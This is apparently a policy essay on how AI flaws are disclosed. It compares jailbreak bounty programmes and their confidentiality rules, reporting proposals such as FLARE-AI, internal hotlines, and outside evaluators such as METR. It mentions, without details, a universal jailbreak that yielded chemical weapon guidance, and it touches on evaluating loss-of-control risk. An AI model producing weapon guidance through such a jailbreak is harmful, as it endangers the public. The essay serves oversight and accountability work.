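In October 2025 the researcher Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

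OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which forbid disclosing any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones". Outsiders who sign such agreements accept much the same silence as employees but are paid far less. The danger of weapons information can justify keeping the prompts and answers secret after a fix, but not hiding that the safeguards once failed.

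Anthropic also has a more open programme for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. So the software procedure can evidently work for some AI flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does, because Anthropic set up the open programme after the US government reportedly forced it to suspend access to the model.

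### Proposals since 2025

Longpre and other researchers proposed a broader reporting system in 2025. Piao and colleagues summarize its main elements as standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass reports on to the other companies affected.

Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, published their own suggestions that year. These focused more narrowly on ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and included principles for programmes that accept reports of them, whether or not the programmes pay a reward. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, both bodies thought the new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful.

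FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, puts several of the earlier ideas into practice. It accepts any kind of flaw, requires answers to only six questions, and can send one report to many developers, coordinators and public databases. Reporters can remain anonymous, which only three of the 12 existing systems allowed. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

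Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each jailbreak, tell every affected company at once, set a limited period of secrecy, and then help the finder publish. It would also publish figures on how long each company takes to fix flaws. Gleave, who runs an organisation that tests models for their developers, knows the present system well and might gain from a better one.

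All these proposals are designed mainly for outsiders. Legal protection for testers usually means that a company will not sue them for breaking its terms of use, which does not release an employee from an employment contract. An employee who could reproduce a flaw on the public version of a product might report it anonymously through FLARE-AI, at some risk. But if the company had tested the wrong version of a model or cut its testing time, an outsider would have nothing to reproduce.

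### Hotlines and safety committees

Researchers inside a company have other routes, which differ in who controls them and whether they can lead to publication.

| Route | Who controls it | Can it publish? | If the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | The company's compliance staff | No | The company's decision stands, though the employee can go to a government authority |
| Safety committee | Executives or directors | Only on the company's behalf | Directors can overrule managers, but the employee cannot overrule the directors |
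| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, using access that the company grants | Yes, within agreed terms | The company may remove confidential material or end the access |

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is the most detailed public example of an internal route for reporting concerns. In the January version, OpenAI (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work. Staff can also take them to the compliance team through the Integrity Line, anonymously if they like. The policy's examples of suitable concerns include misleading outputs and gaps in the launch process, so a wrong figure in a system card would presumably qualify. The policy forbids retaliation and defines it broadly enough to include isolating someone who complained. Compliance staff may pass a concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

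The policy's weak point is that the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, rather than whether they decided correctly. If the head of testing at the invented company knew about the 6% rate and chose to leave 2% in the card, compliance staff under a policy like this one could find that a suitable person had made an informed decision, and close the case. The policy also sets no time limit for safety concerns, although it promises an update within 30 days on reports of misconduct.

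OpenAI tells staff they may go to a regulator or Congress without notifying the company, but it lists leaks to the media as misconduct and mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix on EU law. This is a sensible policy for settling disagreements inside a company, where many complaints will be honest differences of opinion, but it was not meant to inform the public.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy first, in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of that policy was public relations. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI both said that they had a policy but kept it private. Anthropic has since published its policy, which treats internal reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy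 as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI was not sure what legal basis this had, and noted that four of the six major AI companies still had not published a policy.

State law now requires the largest developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel, but a company's own promises may protect employees less than they appear to. AIWI warns that such promises generally create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly grant them and the employment contract doesn't take them away. It also cites research on federal whistleblower laws, in which more than 90% of the retaliation cases against companies came from people who had reported internally. That figure doesn't by itself show that internal reporting is riskier. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 90% of the retaliation cases even if reporting to an outsider were just as risky.

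Staff also have to trust a hotline before they will use it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy.

### Outside evaluators

Unlike a hotline, an evaluator can tell the public what it finds. METR's freedom to do so has grown considerably. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was entirely under confidentiality agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. As late as October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review. METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, but METR kept control of its conclusions.

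Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its results. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. This arrangement is a good answer to most arguments for secrecy, since prompts and training methods stay private while someone outside the company judges how serious a flaw is.

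But METR still needs the companies' goodwill. They give it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has openly described how this affected its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot project with four companies. It offered them a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without an announcement, and it challenged redactions only when it had a strong case. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. These compromises were probably reasonable, but a fully independent researcher would not have had to make them.

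The evaluator's staff also accept restrictions much like those on the company's employees. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes training in which new staff practise answering sensitive questions. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see what it writes. A METR researcher who found a weakness outside the agreed subject might therefore be no freer to publish it than an employee. Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI's staff may be more careful about what they tell evaluators since the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says he was told it was because of how he communicated with METR.

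Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an expert's conclusion is hard to trust without the evidence behind it, and nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. The objection is strong for a broad conclusion such as "the risk is low", but weaker for a narrow one. If METR reran the invented company's test and got 6%, readers would only need to trust that it had counted correctly.

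Even this simple result might not reach them. Under the terms of METR's November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, including an unpublished failure rate. METR could then have told readers that something important was missing, but not that the rate was 6%. A company could instead agree to redact only prompts, methods and other details that are dangerous to publish or valuable to a rival. It could also explicitly allow staff to report weaknesses to METR, and let METR publish the result if the company has not corrected its own figure within 90 days. Employees would then have something close to the disclosure deadline that outside researchers have long relied on for software flaws.
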